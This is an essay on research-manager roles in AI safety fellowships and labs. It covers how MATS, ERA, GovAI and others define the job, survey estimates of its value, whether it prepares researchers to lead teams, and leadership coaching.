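Employers in AI safety appear to disagree about how much research skill a research manager needs. 80,000 Hours doesn't think a research manager has to be a great researcher, and says project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. The Center for AI Safety, however, gives research ability the most weight in a 2026 job-board notice for a research manager, with pay of $170,000 to $260,000. It would rather find a great researcher and develop them as a manager than hire somebody with a management title and weaker research instincts.

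Much of the disagreement comes from using the title "research manager" for two different jobs. 80,000 Hours was reporting the view of Ryan Kidd of MATS, where the mentor supervises the science. At the Center for AI Safety, the research manager is close to a line manager, who finds out why an experiment is failing, proposes new ones, judges how well each researcher is performing and helps with hiring. A research director sets the overall direction, so the research manager is not quite a team lead, but nobody else between the director and the team is there to catch a bad result. Executive coaches might do well in the MATS job but would probably struggle in the one at the Center for AI Safety.

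The title "research manager" has had other meanings too. *Research management*, an older career review that 80,000 Hours describes as based on a shallow investigation, applies it to people who set priorities among an institution's projects, raise funds and handle communications. Fellowship programs also differ in the background they want from research managers. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs fellowships, advertised in *Research Manager, AI Safety* for people with technical or policy research experience. That is a lower bar than being a great researcher.

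There is still some disagreement about whether the Peter principle applies to choosing team leads. By the sales study's definition, an employer that weights research ability most heavily follows the principle only if it gives that ability more weight than the job deserves, and nobody knows how much it deserves. The Center for AI Safety's notice is also less one-sided than its summary suggests. Among applicants without management experience, the Center hopes to attract conscientious, organised people who have mentored or guided others. These qualities are close to the teamwork that predicted good sales managers.

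When choosing a team lead, the most sensible policy is probably to set a high minimum for research skill, then select among the people above it by how well they work with others, not by who is the best researcher. The minimum can be a good deal lower for a research manager in a fellowship, because the mentor can catch scientific mistakes. This approach fits the sales evidence and the case for expertise, but neither shows where to set the minimum.

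Hiring a great researcher and developing them into a manager also works only if people can learn to manage. The sales study can't show whether they can, because it rates each manager by a single average over their whole time in charge. A manager who started badly and improved therefore looks the same as one who was mediocre throughout. The Center for AI Safety offers a yearly stipend for professional development, but its notice doesn't describe any management training.

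### A separate senior track

An organisation can also offer separate career tracks, sometimes called a dual ladder, so that researchers who reach a senior grade can keep rising either as managers or as individual contributors, with similar pay and standing. An excellent experimenter who does not want to manage people can then still get a raise and a better title.

In a column about their study, Benson and colleagues recommend a senior track of this kind and point out that Microsoft and IBM have long had one for engineers. They offer no evidence that it gave either company better managers. There is indirect evidence in the finding that firms with stronger performance pay relied less on sales when they promoted people, which suggests that other rewards can reduce the need to use promotion as a reward. But performance pay didn't remove the problem, and people seem to value a promotion for more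 than the money. A senior track might therefore need a respected title as well as a higher salary to succeed.

For alignment researchers, the title may matter less than control over the work. Suppose a lab pays its senior individual contributors as much as its team leads, but only leads choose research questions and get a large share of the compute. Ambitious researchers would still apply to lead teams, including those who dread managing people. A useful senior track would need to include some freedom to set a research agenda. Anthropic comes close to this in interpretability, where it pairs a research lead with a separate people manager.

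A separate track for senior individual contributors is hard to offer at a small nonprofit with a single team of five. It could also worsen the shortage of people who can supervise juniors, unless senior individual contributors still supervise research. That seems feasible, since fellowship mentors already do this without being line managers. But the track only removes a bad reason for becoming a lead, and those who still take the job need to learn how to do it.

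## The research manager at MATS

Researchers can practise managing people before they lead a team by working as a research manager in a fellowship. MATS has described this job in unusual detail and has asked its fellows and mentors what they get from it.

### From coaching to research management

In summer 2023, MATS offered its 60 fellows optional sessions with five coaches, a service it called Scholar Support. Fellows most often used the sessions to talk about their careers or what to work on next. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain in their report on that summer why MATS paid for coaching. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for a fellow and spent it on technical questions, and a coach could be better than a researcher at giving career or productivity advice. Mentors also help decide which fellows continue to the next phase, so a fellow may not want to tell them about a problem.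 MATS therefore kept the coaches apart from anyone who evaluated fellows.

Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one session, but ten of them used half of the 160 hours. The other 39 averaged about two hours each over eight weeks. A service that people must request reaches those who already know they need help. Two fellows with the same mentor could also have different coaches, who might not notice that the fellows had the same difficulty.

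That autumn, MATS's programme coordinator in London began meeting each of the mentor Ethan Perez's fellows every week, whether or not they asked. The coordinator asked each one how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute they needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez, who got a weekly report. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made this its main form of support for the next cohort and called it research management.

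Fellows lost some privacy under the new arrangement, because a fellow who worried about her mentor's opinion was now confiding in someone who reported to that mentor. MATS reduced the problem by asking for fellows' consent before passing information on, and a separate community manager dealt with conflicts and mental health. Research managers also leave sensitive matters out of their notes. But a fellow who thinks her project is failing still has to decide whether to tell her research manager, who then has to decide whether the mentor needs to know.

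### One fellow's week

Cameron Holmes, who worked as a research manager in London in 2025, describes the job task by task in *About my Job*. Suppose a fellow called Lena is testing whether a small AI model can catch a larger one cheating on programming tasks. On Monday she meets her research manager, Tom, for half an hour. She tells him she has slept badly and kept changing her experiment halfway through. He asks which of her three planned experiments could change her conclusion, and she realises that one of them couldn't. They agree on two goals for the week and list the questions that only her mentor can answer.

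Tom can be useful without understanding every detail of a project. Holmes found that a research manager who knows a project only in outline can still contribute a surprising amount by asking about priorities, collaborators and doubts.

Tom then sends the mentor a short summary that mentions the abandoned experiment but not the sleep. When Lena has her half-hour with the mentor on Wednesday, they can go straight to the results. Many fellows get more time. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them.

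Later in the week Tom does about an hour of follow-up for Lena. He comments on the research plan she must submit halfway through the programme, chases a request for compute and reads a draft grant application. Holmes warns that these hours are uneven and that some fellows want little more than the weekly check-in.

### Caseloads and senior research managers

Six fellows, at an hour and a half each, would take up nine hours of a research manager's week. Holmes's figures come mostly from the extension phase, when fellows work more independently, so the main programme may take more time. The rest of the week goes to mentors, events and MATS's own projects, which in London have included setting up a catering system and looking for new offices.

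Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, uses a caseload of six in his calculation, but that may be low. In its job advertisement, *Senior Research Manager*, MATS expects a team of research managers to support between 20 and 64 fellows, and a new senior research manager to start with three or four people. If the teams stay at that size, each research manager could have anywhere from 5 to about 20 fellows. At the upper end, a manager would have little time for anything like the week that Tom gives Lena.

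The job has grown with the programme. The winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, and the summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025, *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*). MATS's staff page now lists more than two dozen research managers, including a former US diplomat, an actuary, a structural engineer and a man who analysed data for a baseball team for seven years. Many have doctorates, and at least one is a former fellow.

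A senior research manager line-manages other research managers, holds weekly one-to-ones, helps with hiring and is responsible for the team's performance. The team has one to four people, according to the most recent notice from MATS. After becoming a senior research manager, Holmes took on half as many fellows as before and spent less than half the week on them.

Seniors also answer for their team's metrics, which include feedback from fellows. This could discourage research managers from challenging fellows. Holmes finds challenging them hard and has to make a deliberate effort, because a research manager who is supportive but uncritical early on can let a fellow spend weeks on uninformative experiments. The fellow may still rate that manager highly.

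### The skills, and how MATS teaches them

MATS staff have described the job internally as a skill tree, like those in role-playing games, where each person has 15 points to spend. Holmes spent six on people management, four on research supervision, three on project management and two on life coaching. Colleagues divided theirs very differently. Jeffrey Heninger, another research manager, says there is room for this variety because some fellows want to argue about technical details, others need a schedule, and some mostly need to talk about how stressful the programme is.

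People management means noticing what a fellow doesn't mention. Avery Griffin, a former fellow who became a research manager, thinks good research managers learn to work out in 30 minutes how someone is really doing. Project management covers breaking work into tasks, setting weekly goals and following up on them. Life coaching means helping with sleep, motivation or long-term plans. Research supervision is in principle the smallest part of the job, since the mentor does it, but research managers comment on drafts and sometimes on which experiment to run next.

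Holmes and MATS disagree somewhat about how much a research manager needs to know about research. Holmes thinks deep technical knowledge often isn't necessary, though a broad view of the field is. MATS says in its recruitment post that a friendly, supportive person with no technical background can't do the job. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors which skills their research managers should develop, 40% suggested more research experience, and MATS decided to give it more weight in hiring. Mentors may favor the skill they have themselves, but they were also best placed to notice when a research manager had misunderstood a project.

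MATS teaches the job mostly through practice and discussion. In London, the research managers met weekly to discuss difficult, anonymized cases and decide together what they would have done. Each also had a weekly one-to-one with a senior colleague. A staff member said in 2024 that the training concentrates heavily on "managing up", which means working with the person above you so that they can help you. It is unclear from the remark whether research managers learn this for their own use or to teach it, but it is probably some of both, since they spend part of each meeting preparing fellows to get more out of their mentors.

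### Who should write the mentor's report?

That question led to a small dispute after MATS published its winter retrospective. One reader argued that research managers should gradually stop writing progress reports for mentors and help fellows write their own. The reader thought that keeping a senior person informed is among the most important soft skills in research, and that fellows won't learn it if somebody else does it for them.

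A MATS staff member agreed that the skill matters but doubted that the main programme was the place to teach it. Fellows could learn to write updates elsewhere, but they had ten weeks to finish a research project with mentors they could not easily work with otherwise. The staff member suggested teaching it in a workshop near the end or during the four-month extension. Another said that Perez's fellows had edited their reports before he saw them, which is a reasonable compromise.

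The reader's case looks stronger during the extension, when mentors are less available. Looking back on the 2024 extension, MATS found that junior fellows who had rarely worked with a manager were unsure how to use one. People who have never had to say what they need from a manager could well benefit from writing the weekly update themselves.

But a fellow's own report can't fully replace a research manager's. One mentor liked having a check on anything his fellow wouldn't tell him directly. Another switched from group meetings to individual ones because fellows had told the research manager they would prefer it. Fellows might leave both kinds of information out of a report under their own name. It probably makes sense for the fellow to write about the research and for the research manager to add a line or two when something else is wrong. Holmes describes a similar arrangement in 2025, when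 research managers summarised notes for mentors and also helped fellows prepare their own presentations of results.

### What fellows and mentors reported

MATS has surveyed people about both versions of its support, using some of the same questions. These included how large a grant they would have wanted instead of the meetings and how many extra productive hours the meetings had given them.

| | Coaching, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023-24 |
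|---|---|---|
| Fellows who used it | 49 of 60 | 92% of the 56 who answered |
| Likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 22 | 21 |

On these figures, fellows were about as pleased with research management as with the coaching it replaced. The summer figures come from people who chose to book a session, while in winter almost everybody had one. The average held steady even with the less enthusiastic fellows included, which suggests that the total benefit rose. The fall in the average grant means little because one summer fellow answered $40,000 and, when MATS checked, confirmed that it wasn't a typo. If all 49 users replied, that one answer accounts for about a fifth of the average.

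The winter response rate was good, with 56 of 63 fellows completing the final survey. A score of 7.9 is harder to interpret. Readers of the summer report pointed out that people tend to rate generously on ten-point scales, and that the net promoter score, the usual way of scoring such questions, counts a 7 or 8 as neutral. It subtracts the percentage of people who answer 6 or lower from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. On this measure, research management scored +23 among fellows and +7 among mentors, while MATS as a whole scored +74 among fellows.

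The median fellow said research management was a small part of the programme's value. In a later MATS survey of former fellows, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part, and 82% said the same of their peers.

About 15 mentors seem to have answered. They were a little less likely to recommend research management but valued it more highly, at a median equivalent grant of $3,000. All but one wanted to keep the same research manager, and the other wanted to try a different one. The median mentor gained only four productive hours over ten weeks, so much of the value must come from something else, perhaps from hearing about problems sooner. One mentor said that without the research manager's weekly meetings, he would have missed some of his fellow's doubts or noticed them much later.

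Rocket and colleagues also asked whether mentors could have done the research manager's job. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor probably or certainly would have given them better support. But all the mentors said they could have provided some of the value, and 43% said they probably or certainly would have made the time. So at least some fellows would have received part of this help without a research manager.

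Newer results rest on less evidence. In the 2024 extension, MATS found research management more helpful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to work more independently. These findings come from interviews and two surveys, which received 16 and 18 replies from a cohort of 36. MATS acknowledges that respondents may not be typical of all participants.

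### Six fellows at 18%

The most recent headline figure is from Filan, who writes that fellows estimate they get 18% more done on average because of research management. He multiplies this by about six fellows per research manager to get 108%, which means that a manager adds about as much research as one extra fellow would. Filan says it is "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value.

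He doesn't say which cohort the 18% comes from, how many people answered or how MATS worded the question. The winter 2023-24 survey, which is reported more fully, found that fellows thought they had accomplished 14% more on average, with a median of 10%. Rocket and colleagues describe the question about productive hours as functionally similar, but the answers to it were much lower. The median fellow gained 10 hours over ten weeks, which is an hour a week, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Filan's result changes a lot depending on which of these figures he uses.

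| Gain for each fellow | Source of the figure | Extra output from six fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Average cited by Filan | 1.08 fellows |
| 14% | Average, winter 2023-24 | 0.84 fellows |
| 10% | Median, winter 2023-24 | 0.60 fellows |
| 5% | Average hours gained, 21 out of 400 | 0.32 fellows |
| 2.5% | Median hours gained, 10 out of 400 | 0.15 fellows |

If the answers are accurate, the average is the right figure for estimating the total gain, because a few fellows who benefit enormously do add to the sum. But a single high answer can easily distort it. If nine fellows report a gain of 9% and the tenth reports 100%, the average is about 18%. One of Heninger's former fellows claimed a gain of more than 100% in a comment on the post that contains Filan's calculation. That fellow had done research projects before MATS and could imagine having been miserable and unproductive without help,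 so the claim may be sincere and even correct, but nobody can check it.

Large gains are possible in principle. A research manager who talks a fellow out of one pointless two-week experiment has saved a fifth of a ten-week programme. Those two weeks would probably have felt productive at the time, which may be why the question about hours produced lower answers. But a fellow has to guess what she would have done without talking to her research manager. She may credit the manager with a decision she would have reached alone a few days later, or forget where a useful idea came from. She also knows the manager personally, and is answering a survey by the manager's employer.

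MATS is better placed than most employers to replace these guesses with data from a comparison group. It could randomly assign half of a cohort to start weekly meetings at once and the other half to start after the research plans are due. Former fellows already mark those plans out of 100, and they needn't know who had help. With 98 fellows, the trial would reliably detect only a large difference, of nearly 0.6 standard deviations in the marks. Two cohorts would bring that down to about 0.4. Higher marks might not mean better research, because research managers know what the graders look for and could help fellows present their plans better.

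#### What the research manager would otherwise do

Filan's sum counts only what fellows gain. It leaves out the time saved for mentors and the cost of employing the research manager.

MATS could instead spend a research manager's salary on another fellow. Three months of that salary in Berkeley comes to between $32,500 and $45,000. MATS offers each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute, a total of $43,200 before housing, meals and travel. The two cost roughly the same, but the extra fellow also needs a mentor. In winter 2023-24, 95% of mentors said that supervising one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. If a research manager adds as much output as one fellow, the research manager is the better purchase, because MATS gets that output without using more of its mentors' time. If the 10% figure is right, the choice is much closer.

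The amount of research lost when someone becomes a research manager depends on what they would have done instead. Filan has a doctorate in AI but had already decided against a career in research, so he probably would have done little research of his own if he hadn't worked at MATS. A strong researcher who hopes to lead a team would give up more. Suppose she would have produced 50% more than an average fellow. Even if the 18% gain is right, the field has a net loss of about 0.4 of a fellow's output for as long as she does the job, and the loss is 0.9 if the true gain is 10%. She would have to become a noticeably better team lead, or become one sooner, to make up for it.

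## Research-manager jobs as preparation for leading a team

Whether a strong researcher benefits enough from working as a research manager depends on what she learns there. The most direct argument that she does is *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 May 2026. It argues that a three-month contract as a research manager can do more for a research career than another three months of research. The post is aimed at people who have done some AI safety research but don't yet have a full-time job. Its writer had been research manager to six groups at MARS, a mentored research programme.

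### The case for a three-month contract

A fellow spends a three-month fellowship on one project. In the writer's example, a research manager spends it with five groups, each made up of a mentor and three or four fellows. She sees how five mentors run their groups and which mistakes recur. A fellow would need more than a year to take part in that many projects. The writer thinks much of this knowledge is tacit, so people get it only by being around many projects.

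The contract also gives her practice at setting priorities, dividing up work, keeping morale up and getting results published. By the end she knows five mentors at various AI safety organisations and 15 to 20 fellows, some of whom will go on to work at other such organisations. The writer expects that having managed five teams will help her applications for team-lead jobs or for a grant to start a group.

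On the other hand, her own research stops, she may lose momentum on unfinished projects, and managing people can be emotionally taxing. The writer advises anyone without a first-author paper to get one before becoming a research manager, and admits to "partially strawmanning" the alternative. A mentor may hire a fellow after supervising their research for three months, an advantage research managers may struggle to match.

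A research manager also makes fewer project decisions than a full-time fellow does, though she sees far more of them. The fellow puts about 480 hours into her project over 12 weeks. A manager with five groups has fewer than 100 hours for each, and spends many of them discussing work that other people did.

Three months may also be optimistic. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS fellowship for people from varied research backgrounds, advertised a research-manager contract for its 2026–27 winter programme in Cape Town. The job is half-time during preparation, full-time while about 24 fellows are there and half-time again in March. That is the equivalent of 4.5 to 5 months full-time, spread over roughly six months, at $6,000 to $9,000 a month with accommodation. The contract also serves as a trial for a permanent job. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a part-time London post from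 April 2026 with 8 to 14 fellows, could likewise become full-time. Someone who takes such a contract intending to return to research may have to turn down an offer to stay.

### How the job differs between fellowships

What someone learns as a research manager depends a good deal on the employer. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a fellowship in Cambridge in 2023, and Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman's account of it includes estimates of the hours a research manager spent on each fellow.

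| Task | Hours each week | Hours before or after |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly meeting and preparation | 1.5 | |
| Clarifying why the project matters | | 2 to 5 before |
| Comments on drafts, emails and code | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 after |
| Discussing ideas and careers | 0 to 1 | |
| Chance conversations and messages | 0 to 1.5 | |
| Total | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 7 |

Over an eight-week programme, this comes to between 15 and 43 hours for each fellow. The minimum is about what Holmes estimated for MATS, and any time beyond that depended on the fellow. Some fellows wanted research managers to ask about their projects over coffee, but the research managers guessed that others would find this stressful. Most research managers learned to ask each fellow at the start what kind of support would suit them.

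ERA's research managers also helped to hire the fellows, refine their proposals and find them mentors, because ERA accepted people who had no mentor yet. This gave the managers practice in choosing people and shaping projects. But ERA gave little thought to how the projects fitted together, since it wanted to develop researchers and had no agenda of its own. It also worried less than an employer would about keeping people satisfied for years. The job may have narrowed since, because a later ERA job description lists matching fellows with mentors as a duty of whoever runs the programme.

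Most fellows answered ERA's anonymous survey and generally rated research management highly, but some complained that the research managers were too junior. ERA thinks this may have contributed to a feeling that parts of the programme were less professional than they should have been, with urgent last-minute messages and no standard way of approaching possible mentors. ERA isn't sure that more senior people would have wanted the job. One fellow felt that their research manager wasn't very invested in the project, and another had bigger ambitions for the project than the research manager did. These complaints are a problem for the contract idea, which is meant for people early in their careers, because fellows suffer some of the consequences if their research managers learn by making mistakes.

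**GovAI**, an AI policy think tank, gives each research manager many more people. According to its *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, which closed to applicants in February 2026, one person looks after about 15 of the 45 fellows in a London cohort and meets each of them weekly. In Washington, one person looks after about 10 of 20, according to *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. At ERA's minimum weekly hours per fellow, 15 fellows would take more than 22 hours a week, and at ERA's maximum they would take 67. A GovAI research manager can therefore give only a few fellows the fuller support. GovAI may have noticed the strain, because its newer London notice, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, gives a range of 10 to 15 fellows and raises the pay from £75,000–£95,000 to £83,000–£105,000.

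The job is most useful as preparation for hiring. GovAI gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. Its research managers grade applications, interview candidates and make recommendations when the team decides, so they probably judge more people in a year than a new team lead does in five. But fellows leave after three months, so a bad choice harms GovAI much less than it would harm a team of four filling a permanent post. Research managers also have some input when fellows choose their projects in the first two weeks, but supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work.

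GovAI has also advertised for a research manager to support its own staff, which seems closer to a team lead's job. The manager onboards new researchers, holds regular one-to-ones with scholars on one-year posts, helps set and track goals, and supports hiring rounds. A manager with a strong research background could also advise on research direction.

**Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.** *Research Manager, AI Safety* splits the job into 70% research management and 30% running the programme, such as reading groups and speaker events. Research managers get closer to the technical work than at GovAI, helping fellows debug, analyse data and design experiments. They may become co-authors if the mentor and fellow agree. But the Initiative warns applicants that mentors and fellows set the research direction, and that the job won't satisfy anyone who mainly wants a publication record. In *CBAI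 is hiring research managers*, the Initiative's director of operations, Maite, recommended the job to people entering AI safety from teaching, research coordination or programme management. She was looking for people who can already support others and want to get closer to research, rather than researchers who want to learn to manage.

**Pivotal.** Pivotal has come closest of these employers to offering the job as training. In a 2024 call for applicants, it promised an excellent chance to gain research-management experience, on a contract that ran to March 2025 with an option to extend. The full-time salary was £42,000 a year, about half of GovAI's rate. Research managers there have had some say in what fellows study. The fellow who wrote *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* had a legal background and worked with a research manager before the programme to find a direction and a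 suitable mentor.

In 2025 Pivotal Research began choosing mentors first and having applicants apply to them, so that experienced researchers would define the projects from the start. Pivotal's *Applications Open* (2025) presents this as an improvement for fellows, and it probably is one, but the change also leaves research managers with less to decide. Pivotal still expects them to help with scoping, obstacles and career plans.

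**UK AI Security Institute.** Here, a research manager is a line manager. In May 2025 the institute advertised for someone to manage the complexity theorists, game theorists and machine learning researchers on its alignment team, recruit more of them, and give regular feedback. The team also recommends outside projects for funding and supervises them. These decisions can involve large sums, since the Alignment Fund, which the institute runs with other funders, awarded between £50,000 and £1 million per grant in 2025. The team has wide freedom to choose directions, but the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, leads the research, so even this job covers only part of what a team lead does.

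The table compares these jobs with four duties of a team lead. "Feedback" means comments that have no effect on anybody's pay or contract.

| Job | Setting the agenda | Hiring | Reviewing performance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, 2023 | Shapes single projects | Helps to choose fellows | Feedback only | None described |
| GovAI fellowships | Advises fellows as they choose projects | Grades, interviews and recommends | Feedback only | None described |
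| Cambridge Boston | None | Reviews and interviews applicants | Feedback only | None described |
| Pivotal | Helps with scoping, less since 2025 | Unclear | Feedback only | Unclear |
| AI Security Institute | Shared with the chief scientist | Finds and recruits staff | Yes, as line manager | Recommends grants to outside projects |

The institute's job covers far more of a lead's work than the others, but it asks for people who have already managed strong research or engineering teams, so it is a poor place to start. The fellowship jobs are open to less experienced people but leave out most of what makes the institute's job good preparation.

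### What former research managers did next

If research-manager jobs produced team leads, some former research managers should be leading teams by now. Public profiles and posts show what only three of them did next, and none of the three is clearly a team lead.

The closest example is Cameron Holmes, who rose to senior research manager during about a year at MATS and then became a research manager on the AI Security Institute's alignment team. A MATS colleague describes the new role as significantly different from the old one, and it is presumably the line-management job that the institute had advertised. But Holmes had already spent ten years in product management, finishing as a director, so he was not a researcher learning to manage. He says that at MATS he leaned towards managing people and away from research skills. The fellowship seems to have worked as a way into alignment for someone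 who already had relevant experience, much as Maite intended in Cambridge.

Tilman Räuker, who co-wrote ERA's account, moved to another fellowship, Pivotal Research, where he was a contact for people applying to be research managers. The contract post recommends returning to research after a contract. Its writer did so, going from managing groups at MARS to a PIBBSS fellowship rather than a senior job, and was considering a permanent move into research management.

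Daniel Filan is still a research manager at MATS. MATS's recruitment post lists Avery Griffin and Shujaat Mirza as former employees but doesn't mention their next jobs.

Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who write publicly about their careers may differ from those who don't. The absence of team leads is weak evidence against the idea that the job prepares people to lead teams, since MATS began its present form of research management only in late 2023, and few people can have finished the job and had time to be promoted. MATS, GovAI and ERA could provide much better evidence by publishing what all their former research managers now do. They already track their fellows' careers, and the list of former managers would be short.

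### Roles with more say over the research

People can practise leading without becoming research managers. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, written by a MATS employee, recommends several part-time roles and ranks mentoring for Algoverse, an AI research programme, as the best. Algoverse's principal investigators provide the technical expertise, while its mentors manage people, plan projects and comment on ideas and conference submissions as non-experts. Despite its name, the role is therefore much closer to a research manager's than to a fellowship mentor's. Mentors get training at the start, a detailed guide and weekly check-ins on how they are doing, which is more help than many new team leads receive.

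AI Safety Camp offers more authority. A project lead there proposes the research question, helps choose a team from the applicants, and runs the project part-time for a few months. The same writer led a project and found it useful, but lists it well below Algoverse. That order makes sense for the intended readers, who want to become research managers and should look for the role most like that job. For a future team lead, the order should probably be reversed, because fellowships leave out the part of the job that involves choosing a question and dealing with the consequences. The camp doesn't involve salaries or formal reviews, but members can leave at any time, so a lead will soon find out if they have lost interest.

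Both roles fit alongside a full-time job, so they take up evenings and weekends, whereas a contract takes a season away from research. Managing an intern, which the writer did in a job outside AI safety, takes even less time and comes with real responsibility for one person's work. An established researcher can also mentor fellows, which lets her choose the question and keep to her own agenda. But the research manager then has many of the harder conversations for her, so she might tell the programme that she wants to handle some of them.

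### Do the skills carry over?

The main reason to expect research-manager jobs to prepare someone for leading a team is the number of people they work with. A new lead with four reports learns slowly, from only four people. A research manager might hold 120 or more one-to-ones with a single cohort of ten fellows, who differ in ability, confidence and how much help they want. She finds out within weeks whether her advice worked, because she can see whether the project is progressing. Kuhn waited most of a year for that kind of feedback. Her mistakes as a research manager also do less lasting damage, since the fellow has a mentor to fall back on and the programme soon ends.

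A research manager also gets to watch several mentors at work. A researcher who has had only one supervisor may assume that the supervisor's way of running a group is normal, and watching five mentors would correct that.

A contract also tests fit, and is probably a better test than whether someone wants the job. In the laboratory experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, wanting to be a manager did not predict being a good one. After a few months, a researcher knows whether she likes the job, and someone else has seen whether she is good at it. If she dreads every meeting, it is much better to find out during a contract than after taking over a team that depends on her.

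However, a research manager has almost no authority. She can tell a fellow that his work has slipped, but she doesn't decide his pay or whether he keeps his job, and both of them know that he will be gone by the end of the season. A fellowship gives her least reason to have the conversations that Kuhn kept avoiding, about poor performance and about where somebody's career was going over several years. Influencing people is arguably harder without authority, so learning to do it could plausibly make everyday guidance easy once she leads a team. It seems much less likely to prepare her for dismissing someone, because persuasion can't replace dismissal.

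The job may also teach habits that a lead has to unlearn. Holmes had to make an effort to challenge fellows, even though he was an experienced manager. A younger research manager who spends three months helping people pursue their own projects may become good at supporting any project, and then hesitate when she has to stop one as a lead.

Research managers also get little practice at research taste, because other people choose the questions. Employers of senior researchers seem to care about this. In its *Research Director* listing, the AI Security Institute asks for a proven record of leading impactful research teams and typically more than five years of research in areas such as alignment or interpretability. The Center for AI Safety's notice for a research manager suggests the same. Managing five teams on a fellowship may impress these employers less than the contract post suggests, especially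 if the candidate did it instead of writing a strong paper.

Much of the disagreement is about why new leads fail. If they mostly fail because they neglect their people, a research-manager contract is good preparation, and GovAI's version adds a lot of practice at hiring. If they mostly fail by letting the team work for a year on the wrong question, leading a small project at AI Safety Camp would teach them more. Kuhn's account supports the first explanation, but his field was software engineering, where someone else often decides what to build. A research manager can also use other people's projects to practise motivating people and spotting wasted effort, the two things that mattered most in the laboratory experiment. Skills in planning, one-to-ones and judging candidates will probably transfer well, but new leads will mostly have to learn to set an agenda and deal with lasting poor performance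 once they are leading a team.

### Whether there is time for it to pay off

The MATS employee who recommended Algoverse argues that AI is improving so fast that multi-year career plans no longer make sense, or are at least very hard to make well. The usual advice to invest early in skills depends on having a long career in which to use them, which the employee doubts. If the employee is right, three months spent learning to lead a team could be wasted, because the work may change drastically before the researcher gets a team.

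A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume the contract costs three months of one researcher's work, and that a team of four produces half of what it could until its new lead has learned the job. The team then loses two researcher-months in every month of learning. If the contract shortens the learning by $m$ months, and $p$ is the chance that she becomes a lead while the skills are still useful, the contract pays off when

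$$2pm \geq 3, \quad \text{or} \quad m \geq \frac{1.5}{p}$$

| Chance of leading a team in time | Months of learning the contract must save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 6 |
| 10% | 15 |

For someone already promised a team, the contract needs to save only six weeks of learning time, which seems achievable. For someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting one, it would have to save 15 months, which is longer than many leads would take to learn the job without it. A contract that takes five months of work, like the one in Cape Town, raises all of these figures by two thirds. The figures also assume that a badly led team loses half its output, which is a guess, and a smaller loss would raise them further.

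The calculation leaves out what the fellows gain in the meantime. If the more generous MATS survey answers are right, that gain could cover the cost of the contract by itself, and anything the research manager learns would be extra. If the less generous answers are right, it would cover only a small part of the cost.

Fast AI progress also makes it less attractive to decline the contract and spend the time getting better at running experiments. If the people MATS interviewed are right about junior technical work, AI systems may take over running experiments before they learn to tell when a discouraged colleague needs help. On the other hand, if the next few years determine how safely companies build advanced AI, research published this year may matter more than research published later, and months away from research would be a greater loss.

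The objection therefore applies most strongly to the readers the contract post addresses. They have no full-time job yet, so most are probably several years from leading a team, and the case for the contract rests mainly on whether the fellows need them now. The contract makes more sense for a researcher with a few papers who expects to take over a team within a year. But she may be able to start that job straight away with a coach or a good line manager, and would then learn by managing her own team.

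## Coaching for people who lead AI safety work

A new lead can work with a coach while continuing her research. Coaching typically takes about ten hours of conversation, whereas a research-manager contract lasts three months or more. She can also discuss problems in her team with the coach as they come up. Many coaches who advertise to AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and has close ties to the field.

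### From the first call to the last session

Coaches work in different ways, but Lynette Bye's *What's holding you back?* describes a common pattern. Bye has coached people in effective altruism since 2017, mostly on setting priorities and getting work done. Suppose Ruth, the new lead with four reports, books a coach who works as Bye describes.

Ruth starts with a free 30-minute call, where she describes what is going wrong and finds out whether she and the coach get on. If both want to continue, they book four 50-minute sessions, usually two to four weeks apart. Before the first session, she fills in a shared document with her background and the problems she might want to discuss. She writes that she never gets round to planning her team's next six months.

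In the first session the coach asks Ruth where her time goes, and she realises that she spends most mornings fixing one direct report's code. They agree that she will stop for two weeks and use two of those mornings for the plan. At the second session she says she wrote half the plan and then went back to fixing the code, because otherwise she would have had to tell the report that it wasn't good enough. They work out what she will say to him, and she promises to email the coach when she has said it. In the fourth session they look at what has changed and decide whether to continue the coaching.

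Bye's clients commonly stay for 8 to 12 sessions, and she generally ends the coaching when they have dealt with the problems they came with. She keeps sessions confidential unless the law requires disclosure or somebody is in imminent danger. She calls herself blunt and says a coach who concentrates on emotions or relationships would work quite differently. Ruth might do better with that kind of coach for the conversation with her report. Neither kind can tell her whether the research ideas in her plan are good, unless the coach knows the field.

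### Who offers coaching, and at what price

Katie Glass's *TRAILBLAZERS*, a programme for women working on problems such as AI risk and pandemics, best fitted a new team lead. Glass invited new managers and team leads to apply, along with founders and people hoping to lead. Each participant had six one-hour sessions over 12 weeks and could message her in between. Glass had previously managed people at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where she was also the internal coach. Adam Tury, another leadership coach, led technical teams at Amazon and Bloomberg for more than 11 years and has coached effective altruists since September 2022. His experience with technical teams should help a lead whose reports mostly write code.

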